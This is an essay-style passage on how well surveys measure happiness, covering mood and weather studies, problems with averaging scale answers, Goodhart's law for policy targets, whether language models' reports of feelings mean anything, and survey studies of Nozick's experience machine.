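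Some psychologists see no important difference between being happy and thinking you are happy. Michael Argyle wrote in a textbook, quoted by Skidelsky, that "if people say they are happy then they are happy." David Myers holds that the final judge of someone's well-being is, by definition, that person. He cites Jonathan Freedman's remark that if you feel happy you are happy, since that is all the word means. A hedonist could accept Freedman's remark, which is about feelings. But Argyle's claim is about what people say, so it is true only if people say what they believe and are right about what they feel. Anonymity may discourage lying, but it can't correct people's mistakes about their own feelings.

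The psychologist Daniel Kahneman has a narrower doubt, about memory. He thinks a person's happiness over a month depends on how happy they were at each moment of it, and that they may remember those moments badly. Suppose a woman would have rated the seven days of a holiday 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 and 2. The average is a little over 7, but if asked at the airport, still angry about the last day, she may say 4. Kahneman's remedy is to ask people how happy they are hour by hour for several weeks and then average the answers. This would correct errors of memory like hers but not mistakes in the hourly answers, and according to Skidelsky, Kahneman doesn't think people make mistakes about how happy they are right now.

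### A gloomy room and a rainy day

Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore suspected that people asked about their whole lives often answer based on their current mood. Schwarz had noticed that his own life seemed better on some days than on others, although nothing important had changed. A rival explanation was that a bad mood brings bad memories to mind, and people then judge their lives by those memories.

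Schwarz and Clore (2003), in *Mood as Information*, describe how they tried to separate the two. They used a small, dark, soundproofed room that had once served for hearing experiments with monkeys. They told some students that earlier visitors had felt tense and depressed in it, told others that earlier visitors had felt elated, and told the rest nothing. The students listened to piano notes for a supposed memory test. While they waited, they wrote a detailed description of a happy or sad event in their lives and then rated their satisfaction with life.

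Sad memories had little effect on the ratings of students who could blame the room for how they felt. The memories alone therefore can't explain the ratings, because all the students who wrote about a sad event had one in mind, whatever they believed about the room. Beliefs about the room made no such difference to the ratings of students in a happy mood, perhaps because people feel less need to explain a good mood.

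In a second experiment, an interviewer telephoned students on the first two sunny days of spring or on rainy days after winter weather had returned. Students said they were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days, unless the interviewer began by asking about the weather. Once she had drawn their attention to the rain, students no longer treated their low mood as evidence about their lives.

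On this account, two students with the same low mood and the same life can give different answers because only one of them realizes that the rain caused her mood. Both can be sincere, but the other student has based a belief about her life on a feeling that had nothing to do with it. Her answer is therefore a biased measure of life satisfaction, though it may be the more useful of the two to a researcher who wants to know how she feels that afternoon.

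### Did the weather effect survive?

The experiments were small. The 1983 paper, *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, reports 61 students in the room study and 84 people in the weather study, or about ten and fourteen, respectively, in each combination of conditions. In *Rain & Happiness*, Simonsohn (2015) puts the apparent effect of the weather at 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, and notes that people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse in it differ by about 1.5.

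Larger studies have found nothing of this size. An Australian survey with 90,000 observations showed an effect close to zero, by Simonsohn's account. Lucas and Lawless (2013) found no effect in about a million Americans, even on unseasonably sunny or cloudy days. The check on unseasonable days addresses a possible objection that the first sunny day of spring isn't like the fifty-third sunny day of summer. Simonsohn adds that the 1983 effect came from the rainy days anyway, which followed several other rainy days.

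A better defence is that the Australians had answered many other questions first and might already have attributed their mood to something else. Simonsohn replies that the Illinois students had also been awake for hours before the phone call, judging their lectures and their friends. Schwarz has objected that the experiment was about how people explain their moods, and that the later studies didn't measure mood. That is a fair point about the theory, and Simonsohn agrees that the failures don't refute the theory.

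The weather may still have some effect on people's answers. The economists who analysed the Australian survey evidently thought it did, since they titled a version of their paper *Weather Matters; Climate Doesn't*. *The impact of daily weather conditions on life satisfaction*, by Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad, reports a statistically significant effect in two Canadian health surveys, stronger in women and in people with poor health. PsyPost's *Can sunshine make you happier?* describes another large study in which sunshine on the day of the interview was associated with higher well-being, while sunshine after the interview was not. A small effect that shows up in some very large samples seems likely, but one bigger than the gap between newlyweds and the newly widowed seems unlikely.

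The broader claim, that people use whatever happens to be on their minds, has other support of mixed quality. In one experiment by Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Schwarz, students said how many dates they had been on in the last month and how happy they had been. The correlation between the two answers was 0.66 when the question about dates came first and close to zero when it came second. In other studies, finding a dime on a photocopier or receiving a chocolate bar raised people's ratings of their lives. The blog post *A Critical Review of Schwarz and Strack's (1999) "Reports of Subjective Well-Being"* calls the evidence for this line of research weak and selectively cited. A more recent study of people in daily life, *Affect and satisfaction time dependency*, found that they tend to draw on their current emotions when they judge their satisfaction, but the study is correlational, so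 something else could be affecting both.

### Listening to Stravinsky while watching a dial

Kahneman's hourly questions avoid most of these problems because a person asked how she feels now is supposed to consult her mood. The method still relies on the assumption that asking does not damage that mood. Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein tested this assumption in *The pursuit and assessment of happiness may be self-defeating*, using Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*. They chose the piece because its discords leave many listeners unsure whether they are enjoying it.

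One group simply listened to music. A second group tried to feel as happy as possible while listening, a third moved a slider throughout to show how happy they were, and a fourth did both. Before and after the music, everyone rated their happiness and mood on nine-point scales and adjusted a drawing of a face until its smile or frown matched how they felt.

People who used the slider ended up less happy, both by their own ratings and by the drawn face. People who tried to be happy also ended up less happy, though mainly on the question about mood. Both results fit John Stuart Mill's warning that asking yourself whether you are happy stops you from being happy.

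But Schooler and his colleagues point out another explanation. Perhaps the slider didn't spoil the music, and the people who used it just knew better how little they had enjoyed it. The others, when asked afterwards, may have reasoned that they ought to be happier because they had just been listening to music. On the first explanation, monitoring made people less happy, and their reports reflected that. On the second, both groups felt the same and only their reports differed. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because it measured happiness only by asking people. The researchers also call the experiment preliminary.

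Some later evidence suggests that the danger is limited. Psychologists had people turn a dial during a funny film to show how amused they were. They afterwards reported about as much amusement as people who watched without a dial, and their facial expressions, heart rates and sweating were also similar. But a funny film isn't very ambiguous, so listening to Stravinsky may be a better model for wondering whether one is happy on the whole.

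Schooler and his colleagues also asked 475 people about their plans for New Year's Eve at the end of 1999 and wrote to them again in the next two months. Eighty-three per cent had enjoyed it less than they expected. On a ten-point scale, enjoyment fell short of expectations by 2.43 points among people who planned a big party, 1.57 among those who planned a small one, and 0.9 among those who planned nothing. This fits the idea that trying to be happy makes people less happy, but it is weak evidence because someone who predicts a 10 cannot enjoy the night more than expected. People with high hopes would therefore have fallen further short even if effort did no harm.

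### Having a feeling and noticing it

These studies rely on a distinction between having an experience and taking stock of it. Schooler calls taking stock *meta-awareness*. He thinks that we feel better or worse at every waking moment but notice this only now and then, because we are too busy to keep checking. His example is flow, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for being so absorbed in a difficult task that you have no attention to spare for how you feel. People in this state say afterwards that it was as good as anything they have known. The woman who was happy in her garden without thinking about it would be an everyday example of experience without meta-awareness.

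Schooler claims that people can get a feeling wrong even while attending to it, because they have to put something nonverbal into words. When this is hard, they fall back on guesses about what they ought to feel. This is more worrying than people failing to notice their feelings, which a well-timed question would be enough to fix.

Schooler and colleagues use experiments in which people had to give reasons for their likings to support the idea that people can be wrong about what they enjoy. Tasters who just rated five strawberry jams agreed fairly well with professional judges, but tasters who first listed their reasons hardly agreed with them at all. Professional judges may not be the right standard for what someone else likes, so a follow-up study compared people's choices with their own later satisfaction. Participants chose an art poster to take home, some after analysing why they liked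 each one. Two weeks later, those who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters than the others and less likely to have hung them up. If the analysis had changed what they enjoyed, they should have gone on enjoying the poster they picked. More likely, it temporarily changed their opinion about what they enjoyed.

Among these experiments, this result comes closest to what step 5 of the original argument requires, which is believing you are happy without being happy. Asking the visitors for reasons was enough to produce the mistake, without hypnosis. But the mistake was small and lasted no more than two weeks, so it doesn't show that someone could be wrong in the same way about whether she is happy at all, or could stay wrong for life.

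### Adding up the answers

Even if everyone reports their happiness accurately, researchers still have difficulty combining the answers. Suppose people in two groups can answer "not happy", "fairly happy" or "very happy". Everyone in group A answers "fairly happy". In group B, half answer "not happy" and half answer "very happy". To compare the groups' averages, researchers need to give each answer a number.

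| Score for not, fairly and very happy | Average of A | Average of B | Happier group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | neither |
| 0, 1, 3 | 1 | 1.5 | B |
| 0, 2, 3 | 2 | 1.5 | A |

All three ways of scoring keep the answers in the same order. They differ in whether the step from "fairly" to "very" is as big as the step from "not" to "fairly", which the survey didn't measure. Printing the numbers 0, 1 and 2 on the form wouldn't guarantee that people who circled 2 felt twice as far above the bottom of the scale as those who circled 1.

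For some pairs of groups, the scoring doesn't affect which one ranks higher. If group C has fewer people than group D in the bottom box and more in the top one, C has the higher average score however we space the numbers. But people who tick the same box can still differ widely in how happy they are. Similarly, if a form asks whether you earn over £50,000, two towns can have the same number of ticks but very different average incomes because one of them contains a billionaire.

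Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* that, without assumptions about how happiness is distributed within each group, survey answers will almost never show which group is happier on average. Economists usually assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Bond and Lang reply that this settles the ranking only if both curves have exactly the same spread.

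Which of two groups has the higher average happiness can depend on the scale used to measure it. Let *x* be a person's happiness, and suppose it follows a bell curve in each group, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 in the first group and a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 2 in the second. The first group has the higher average. Now measure happiness by e^*x* instead of *x*. People stay in the same order from least to most happy, and everyone gives the same survey answer as before. But the average of e^*x* for a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*² is e^(*μ* + *σ*²/2), which is e^1.5, or about 4.5, for the first group and e^1.8, or about 6.0, for the second. The second group now has the higher average because the new scale gives more weight to the very happy, and the more spread-out group has more of them.

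In a companion paper, Bond and Lang re-examined nine well-known results, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness and the finding that people are least happy in middle age. None of them held without an assumption about the distribution of happiness. The results could still be true, but anyone who says married people are happier on average is, knowingly or not, assuming something about the spacing of the scale.

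One response is to report how many people chose the lowest answer instead of reporting averages. That may be enough for a government that mainly wants to reduce misery. Another response is to argue that some spacings between the answers are more believable than others, which requires evidence from outside the questionnaire.

### What people do after they answer

Economists who trusted people's choices over their words largely stopped trying to measure feelings until interest revived in the 1970s, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales*. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) compare people's reported feelings with their choices. They call an answer such as "8 out of 10" a made-up number on a scale that doesn't exist, then ask whether it predicts anything.

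One study used about 700,000 observations from three countries over four decades to examine "get-me-out-of-here actions", in which someone leaves a job, a partner or a neighbourhood, or goes into hospital. A single numerical rating of a person's feelings predicted these actions better than a set of economic and social facts about the person. In one example from Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive*, people who rated their job satisfaction 6 out of 7 had a 10 per cent chance of quitting.

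Kaiser and Oswald report that the relationship was also close to a straight line, so each step down the scale raised the chance of leaving by a similar amount. For the invented groups A and B, this makes scoring the answers 0, 1 and 2 look more sensible than scoring them 0, 1 and 3. It isn't proof, because the feelings might be unevenly spaced and their effect on leaving might be uneven in a way that cancels this out. But it would be quite a coincidence if that happened with jobs, marriages and homes alike.

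I think these findings show that the answers aren't just noise. They show less clearly whether the answers reflect people's feelings or their beliefs about their feelings. A woman leaves her job when she believes it is making her miserable, so her resignation supports the link between her report and her belief at least as strongly as the link between her report and her feelings. The hypnotist's subject, who believes she is happy but feels nothing pleasant, would presumably rate her job a 7 and stay in it.

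Other people's ratings provide a limited check on self-reported happiness. In 14 studies that Schooler and his colleagues cite, people's ratings of their own happiness correlated at between 0.41 and 0.66 with ratings by their friends and spouses. A spouse can judge from a person's face, but has also heard, often for years, what the person says about their own happiness, so the spouse's rating isn't fully independent.

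Skidelsky finds a puzzle in all such checks. To test whether reports of happiness are accurate, we have to compare them with something else, such as smiling or a pleasant life. If the reports agree with it, we seem to learn nothing new from them, and if they disagree, we distrust them. He takes his answer from Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer. The first thermometers had to agree broadly with the human hand, or nobody would have believed that they measured heat. People could then use them to correct the hand in some cases, such as when the same water feels cold to a warm hand and warm to a cold one, but they couldn't have done so in every case.

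Surveys can refine what we already believe about happiness and occasionally overturn it. Skidelsky gives the example of a study by Oswald and Stephen Wu that ranked Louisiana high among American states for life satisfaction despite Hurricane Katrina. Oswald and Wu checked other data and urged caution, noting that the people who stayed weren't a random sample.

### When the scale moves

Comparisons over time depend on people using the scale the same way in both years. Long-running surveys therefore have the same problem as the coffee taster who couldn't tell whether the taste or his standards had changed. If people's feelings and their standards for saying "7" both rise by one point in 20 years, the average report will stay flat, and a researcher who reads it literally will wrongly conclude that people are no happier.

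Language can have the same effect between countries. Skidelsky mentions the suggestion that English people seem happier than Poles only because English speakers use the word "happy" more lightly than Poles use the Polish equivalent.

If people who say 6 today quit their jobs about as often as people who said 6 in the 1990s, that is some evidence that a 6 still means what it did. The evidence is only partial, because it may have become easier to find another job, or people may have become less willing to put up with a dull one.

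### When the report becomes the target

So far, hardly anyone in these studies has gained from the answers. Kaiser and Oswald's respondents, for example, had no reason to rate a bad marriage 7. The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer have warned that if governments tried to maximise reported happiness, both governments and respondents would have reasons to distort it.

A minister who has promised to raise the national average for reported happiness from 6.8 to 7 could pay for better treatment of depression, which is slow and expensive. She could also move the interviews from February to the start of the summer holidays, or have respondents asked about their children just before they are asked about life as a whole. If even some of the experiments on mood and question order are right, these changes could raise the average without making anyone happier. Researchers normally try to remove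 such effects or at least keep them constant, but the minister could use them to keep her promise at little expense. This could happen without any dishonesty if her officials tried out several questionnaires in good faith and preferred the one that seemed to "work best".

Survey respondents can have their own reasons to misreport how happy they are. If the unhappiest towns get extra money, a contented resident may tick "not happy" to help fund a new swimming pool. If she likes the minister, she may overstate her happiness. One answer out of thousands makes little difference, but a false answer takes no extra effort, and a campaign could persuade many of her neighbours to do the same.

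Goodhart's law applies here too, and it limits what Kaiser and Oswald's evidence can justify. They showed that reports predicted behaviour when people had no particular reason to distort them. A worker who gives her job a 7 because her boss will see the form is no less likely to quit. Checking whether reports still predict behaviour could therefore help detect distortion. If reported job satisfaction rises for three years and resignations don't fall, somebody should look at how the ministry is collecting the reports.

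Lang would rather governments didn't rely on such a score at all. According to Medical Xpress (2019), he wants them to look beyond national income to indicators such as suicide, longevity, illness and environmental damage. Bond adds that people find a single summary score "really seductive" and that using several measures is usually better policy. Several measures are harder to manipulate than one, but officials can still reclassify a suicide as an accident, and long lives can be unhappy. Asking people how they feel can still be an excellent way to find out whether a policy has helped, even if ordering a ministry to improve their answers is a poor idea.

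### Language models that describe feelings

Developers can change a language model's self-reports far more directly than a minister can change a survey. A model learns from text in which people describe their joys and pains, so it can produce such descriptions whether or not it has any. Further training can make it produce statements that it is content, suffering, or only a tool. If a company trained a model to sound cheerful because customers liked it, the cheerful sentences would be evidence about the training. The inflated grades in Africa and Ting's 2025 experiments could at least be compared with an outside score, but there is no agreed outside score for how a model feels, or for whether it feels anything.

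We can check people's reports of happiness against their facial expressions, their resignations and their spouses' opinions, and we know that other people have bodies and brains like ours. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings and may be able to trace what caused it to write "I am happy", but they would still need to know which internal states, if any, are pleasant. Functionalists think that a state is pleasure if it plays the right part in a system, so they can hope to find out, but they would first have to say what that part is in something built so differently from an animal. Giving a model a way to end conversations and counting how often it did so, as Kaiser and Oswald counted people leaving their jobs, would not help much either, because training could change how often the model left as easily as it changes what the model says.

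## Surveys: what people say they value and whom they call happy

Researchers can also use questionnaires to ask people what they would give up to be happy. Nozick predicted that most people would refuse his experience machine, but he didn't test this. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) put Nozick's case to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of them (84 per cent) chose reality.

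Their reasons support Nozick less than their number does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused had ignored some part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Some said they had responsibilities to others, although Nozick's story lets everyone plug in. About 9 per cent said it would be depressing to come out every two years. A hedonist could also refuse because of possible breakdowns or depressing intervals, since both are unpleasant.

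### People who are already in the machine

Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by asking students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives so far in an experience machine. In the wording quoted in *A Response to Experience Machine* (2022), the staff apologise for connecting the wrong person and offer a choice between returning to real life and staying connected with no memory of the conversation.

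De Brigard gave three groups of 24 students different information about the life outside. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54 per cent of those told nothing about it wanted to leave, compared with 13 per cent of those told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison. Of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50 per cent wanted to leave, which is one student fewer than in the group told nothing.

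De Brigard's explanation is *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes some of the evidence for it. In one study, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random for filling in a survey. Only about 10 per cent accepted an offer to swap, although on average about half should have preferred the other gift. In another, researchers offered six combinations of price and reliability to two groups of electricity customers. One group had reliable, expensive service, and the other had cheaper, less reliable service. In each group, about 60 per cent chose the option labelled as their present service, and only 6 per cent chose what the other group had.

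The *reversal test* checks for status quo bias by presenting the same option as a change in one version of a question and as the status quo in the other. If people refuse both to enter the experience machine and to leave it, they can't be choosing only by how real each life is.

De Brigard's results only partly pass this test. If people simply preferred the life they had, nobody would have left the machine, yet 13 of the 24 students who knew nothing about the outside world chose to leave. The bias alone also can't explain why so many more left for Monaco than for prison. The Internet Encyclopedia compares the refusals of Nozick's machine only with the 13 per cent figure from the prison scenario. This makes the reversal look much more dramatic than it was, because those students were choosing between a familiar life and a prison cell.

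De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still thinks that such biases and risk aversion may explain the reluctance to plug in. He also points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfilment in simulated experiences.

### Keeping the people you know

The philosopher Basil Smith noticed another difference between the two questions. Someone who leaves De Brigard's machine loses everyone she has ever known. Wanting to keep your friends isn't irrational, so refusing to leave for that reason shouldn't count as bias.

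Weijers later tested how much relationships matter. In a talk, *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), he reported offering 140 Americans, recruited online, a permanent place in a machine that serves one person. He asked them to ignore the effects on others and say what would be best for themselves, and 42 per cent accepted. When he told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, and that they would never see them again, 68 per cent accepted.

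Weijers concluded that reality isn't all that good without family. But the result also partly supports Nozick. Both machines offered enhanced versions of the people the respondent loved, so anyone who cared only about how it felt to be with them had the same reason to enter in both cases. The additional respondents who stayed out in the first case seem to have wanted the actual people. That is a preference about circumstances, even if it isn't a preference for "contact with reality" in general. Some may also have been unable to forget that their families would miss them, despite the instructions.

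In the same talk, Weijers put the effect of status quo bias at 25 per cent, with a question mark on either side of the number, and wondered whether most or all of that effect was really about relationships.

### Choosing for Boris

In his 2014 paper, Weijers tried to remove the bias by having students choose for a stranger called Boris. Boris learns that he has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences took place in the machine. He must now choose one permanently, and he will forget having chosen. The students had to say what was best for Boris, ignoring his family and society. About 55 per cent of roughly 80 students chose the machine, compared with 16 per cent who would have entered Nozick's machine.

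Several things changed at once between the two stories, so the whole gap can't be due to status quo bias. An earlier run in 2011 isolates one of the changes. When Boris had already spent half his life in a machine, 75 of 124 students (60 per cent) thought he should connect. When he was offered a place, 45 of 93 (48 per cent) did. The 12-point difference fell just short of statistical significance.

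In his talk, Weijers divided a total gap of 40 points into these 12, another 12 for choosing on a stranger's behalf instead of one's own, and 16 for removing distractions from Nozick's story. If both 12-point steps reflect status quo bias, that bias accounts for 24 of the 40 points. It is doubtful that the second step does, though, because people may care less about whether a stranger's life is real. Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* also notes that some people who reject the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it permanently, which could reflect either bias about their own lives or carelessness about other people's.

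### When the pleasure is equal

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that choosing the machine for Boris doesn't show that a respondent is a hedonist, because the machine offered him a far more enjoyable life. A respondent might value pleasure most but give some weight to reality. If she scores the machine at 9 for pleasure, and real life at 7 (5 for pleasure and 2 for being real), she will send Boris to the machine even though she thinks he loses something by going.

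Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Seventy-three of them, or 90 per cent, said he should choose the real life. Of the other eight, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The form had no box for "equally good", the answer a hedonist should have given. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, this severely undermines the study. Rowland replies that respondents also explained their answers, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. That reply is reasonable, but the study has a second problem, which Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, calls the Freebie Problem. The set-up makes it irrational to choose one of the options. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that only pleasure matters should still send Boris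 to reality, because he loses nothing by it and reality might be worth something. Rowland's result suggests that few people are certain that reality is worthless, but it doesn't show how much pleasure they would give up for it.

### A pill instead of a tank

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) tested less outlandish alternatives to Nozick's machine. The Internet Encyclopedia reports that 29 per cent of people in their study accepted a short version of the machine, but 53 per cent accepted a pill that would give them pleasant experiences. When the pill would improve their overall functioning instead, 89 per cent accepted it.

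A person who takes the pill still sees the real world and meets her real friends. She gives up only the link between her feelings and what is going on around her, so she might feel delighted at a funeral. Her life is closer to that of Smart's electrode operator than to life in Nozick's tank, so the rise from 29 to 53 per cent doesn't show that the tank and its electrodes had scared people away from a life they would otherwise have wanted. About half of the respondents would accept feelings that no longer reflected what was happening around them, provided they kept their real surroundings and friends.

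### Whom people call happy

Someone who refuses the machine might still call the person inside it happy. *The Ordinary Concept of Happiness (and Others Like It)* (Phillips, Misenheimer and Knobe, 2011) examined how people use the word. Some participants read about a woman called Maria, who felt good from day to day and was pleased with her life when she reflected on it. In one version she was a mother whose children loved her, and in another she spent her time chasing popularity among celebrities. Participants were less inclined to call the second Maria happy, although her feelings and her opinion of her life were equally favourable in both versions. In the versions where she felt bad and disliked her life, the kind of life she led made little difference to whether participants called her *unhappy*.

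Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues found in *True Happiness* (2017) that the moral quality of a person's life affected judgements of happiness in a way that beliefs about the person's state of mind didn't explain. This is evidence against the idea that participants disbelieved the story and assumed that the shallow Maria must be miserable underneath. The same effect appeared among academics, including some who study happiness.

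So someone can feel happy and think she is happy without other people fully agreeing that she is. This fits Smart's view that the word is partly evaluative. The shallow Maria's lower rating doesn't show that she lacks some state of mind, and it isn't a flat denial that she is happy. Some participants may also have taken "happy" to mean well-being. But the friend who says that happiness is just the perception of happiness can't cite ordinary usage as support, because Maria perceived herself as happy in both stories.

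### What a majority can show

Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, set out the experience machine argument as a series of premises. One premise is that the vast majority of reasonable people, when told to ignore their responsibilities to others, prefer reality to the machine. The next is that the best explanation of this preference is that reality matters to them for its own sake. Surveys can test the first premise directly, and they can test rival explanations by changing the story. On the evidence so far, the first premise is true for Nozick's own wording but false for some cleaner versions, and the second is at best partly true.

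Neither premise implies that reality is good for anyone, so Silverstein's gap between what we care about and what is good for us remains. Hedonism likewise wouldn't become true if 90 per cent of people chose to enter the tank. A philosopher can still argue that the best explanation for widespread agreement is that people are recognising a truth, but that argument weakens each time a change of wording shifts the answers by 20 points.

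Philosophers' answers are not much more reliable than other people's. Löhr found them only slightly more consistent across different versions of the thought experiment. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the laypeople had misimagined the case in some way. One philosopher said he would stay out because his girlfriend would be sad.

The substitution step relies on the principle that a difference you never notice makes no difference to how good your life is. Weijers says that people answer confidently when he asks them roughly whether this is true. But when he asks whether an insult behind your back makes your life worse if you never feel its effects, their answers often contradict what they just said. Surveys may therefore be a poor test of the principle, since a researcher could find a majority for or against it depending on whether she stated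 it in general terms or gave an example.

### The step that these studies leave out

The machine and pill studies all concern the move from circumstances to feelings. Boris really enjoys himself in the machine, and the pill really makes people feel good. Phillips and his colleagues described Maria as having both pleasant feelings and a favourable opinion of her life, so their results can't show which mattered more to the participants. None of these experiments tests the move from feelings to belief, in which someone thinks she is happy but has no pleasant feelings.

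A suitable story would adapt the belief machine. Clara has an implant that switches itself on and off every other year. While it is on, she is convinced that she is very happy, and says so to anyone who asks, but she feels hardly any pleasure. While it is off, she has many pleasant feelings and correctly believes that she is fairly happy. Her job, her friends and her treatment of other people stay the same. She must choose to have the implant permanently on or off, and she will forget choosing. Respondents would say which option is better for Clara, or that both are equally good, and whether she is happy while the implant is on.

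Since Clara has spent half her life in each condition, neither is the status quo. The Freebie Problem doesn't arise either, because she has a more favourable belief with the implant on but more pleasure with it off. Keeping her conduct the same prevents moral disapproval from affecting the answers, as it may have with Maria.

The most likely problem with the study is that respondents won't believe the story. Many will assume that a woman who is convinced she is very happy must be feeling something pleasant. The researcher should therefore also ask respondents how much pleasure Clara feels while the implant is on, and separately analyse the answers of those who say "a lot".
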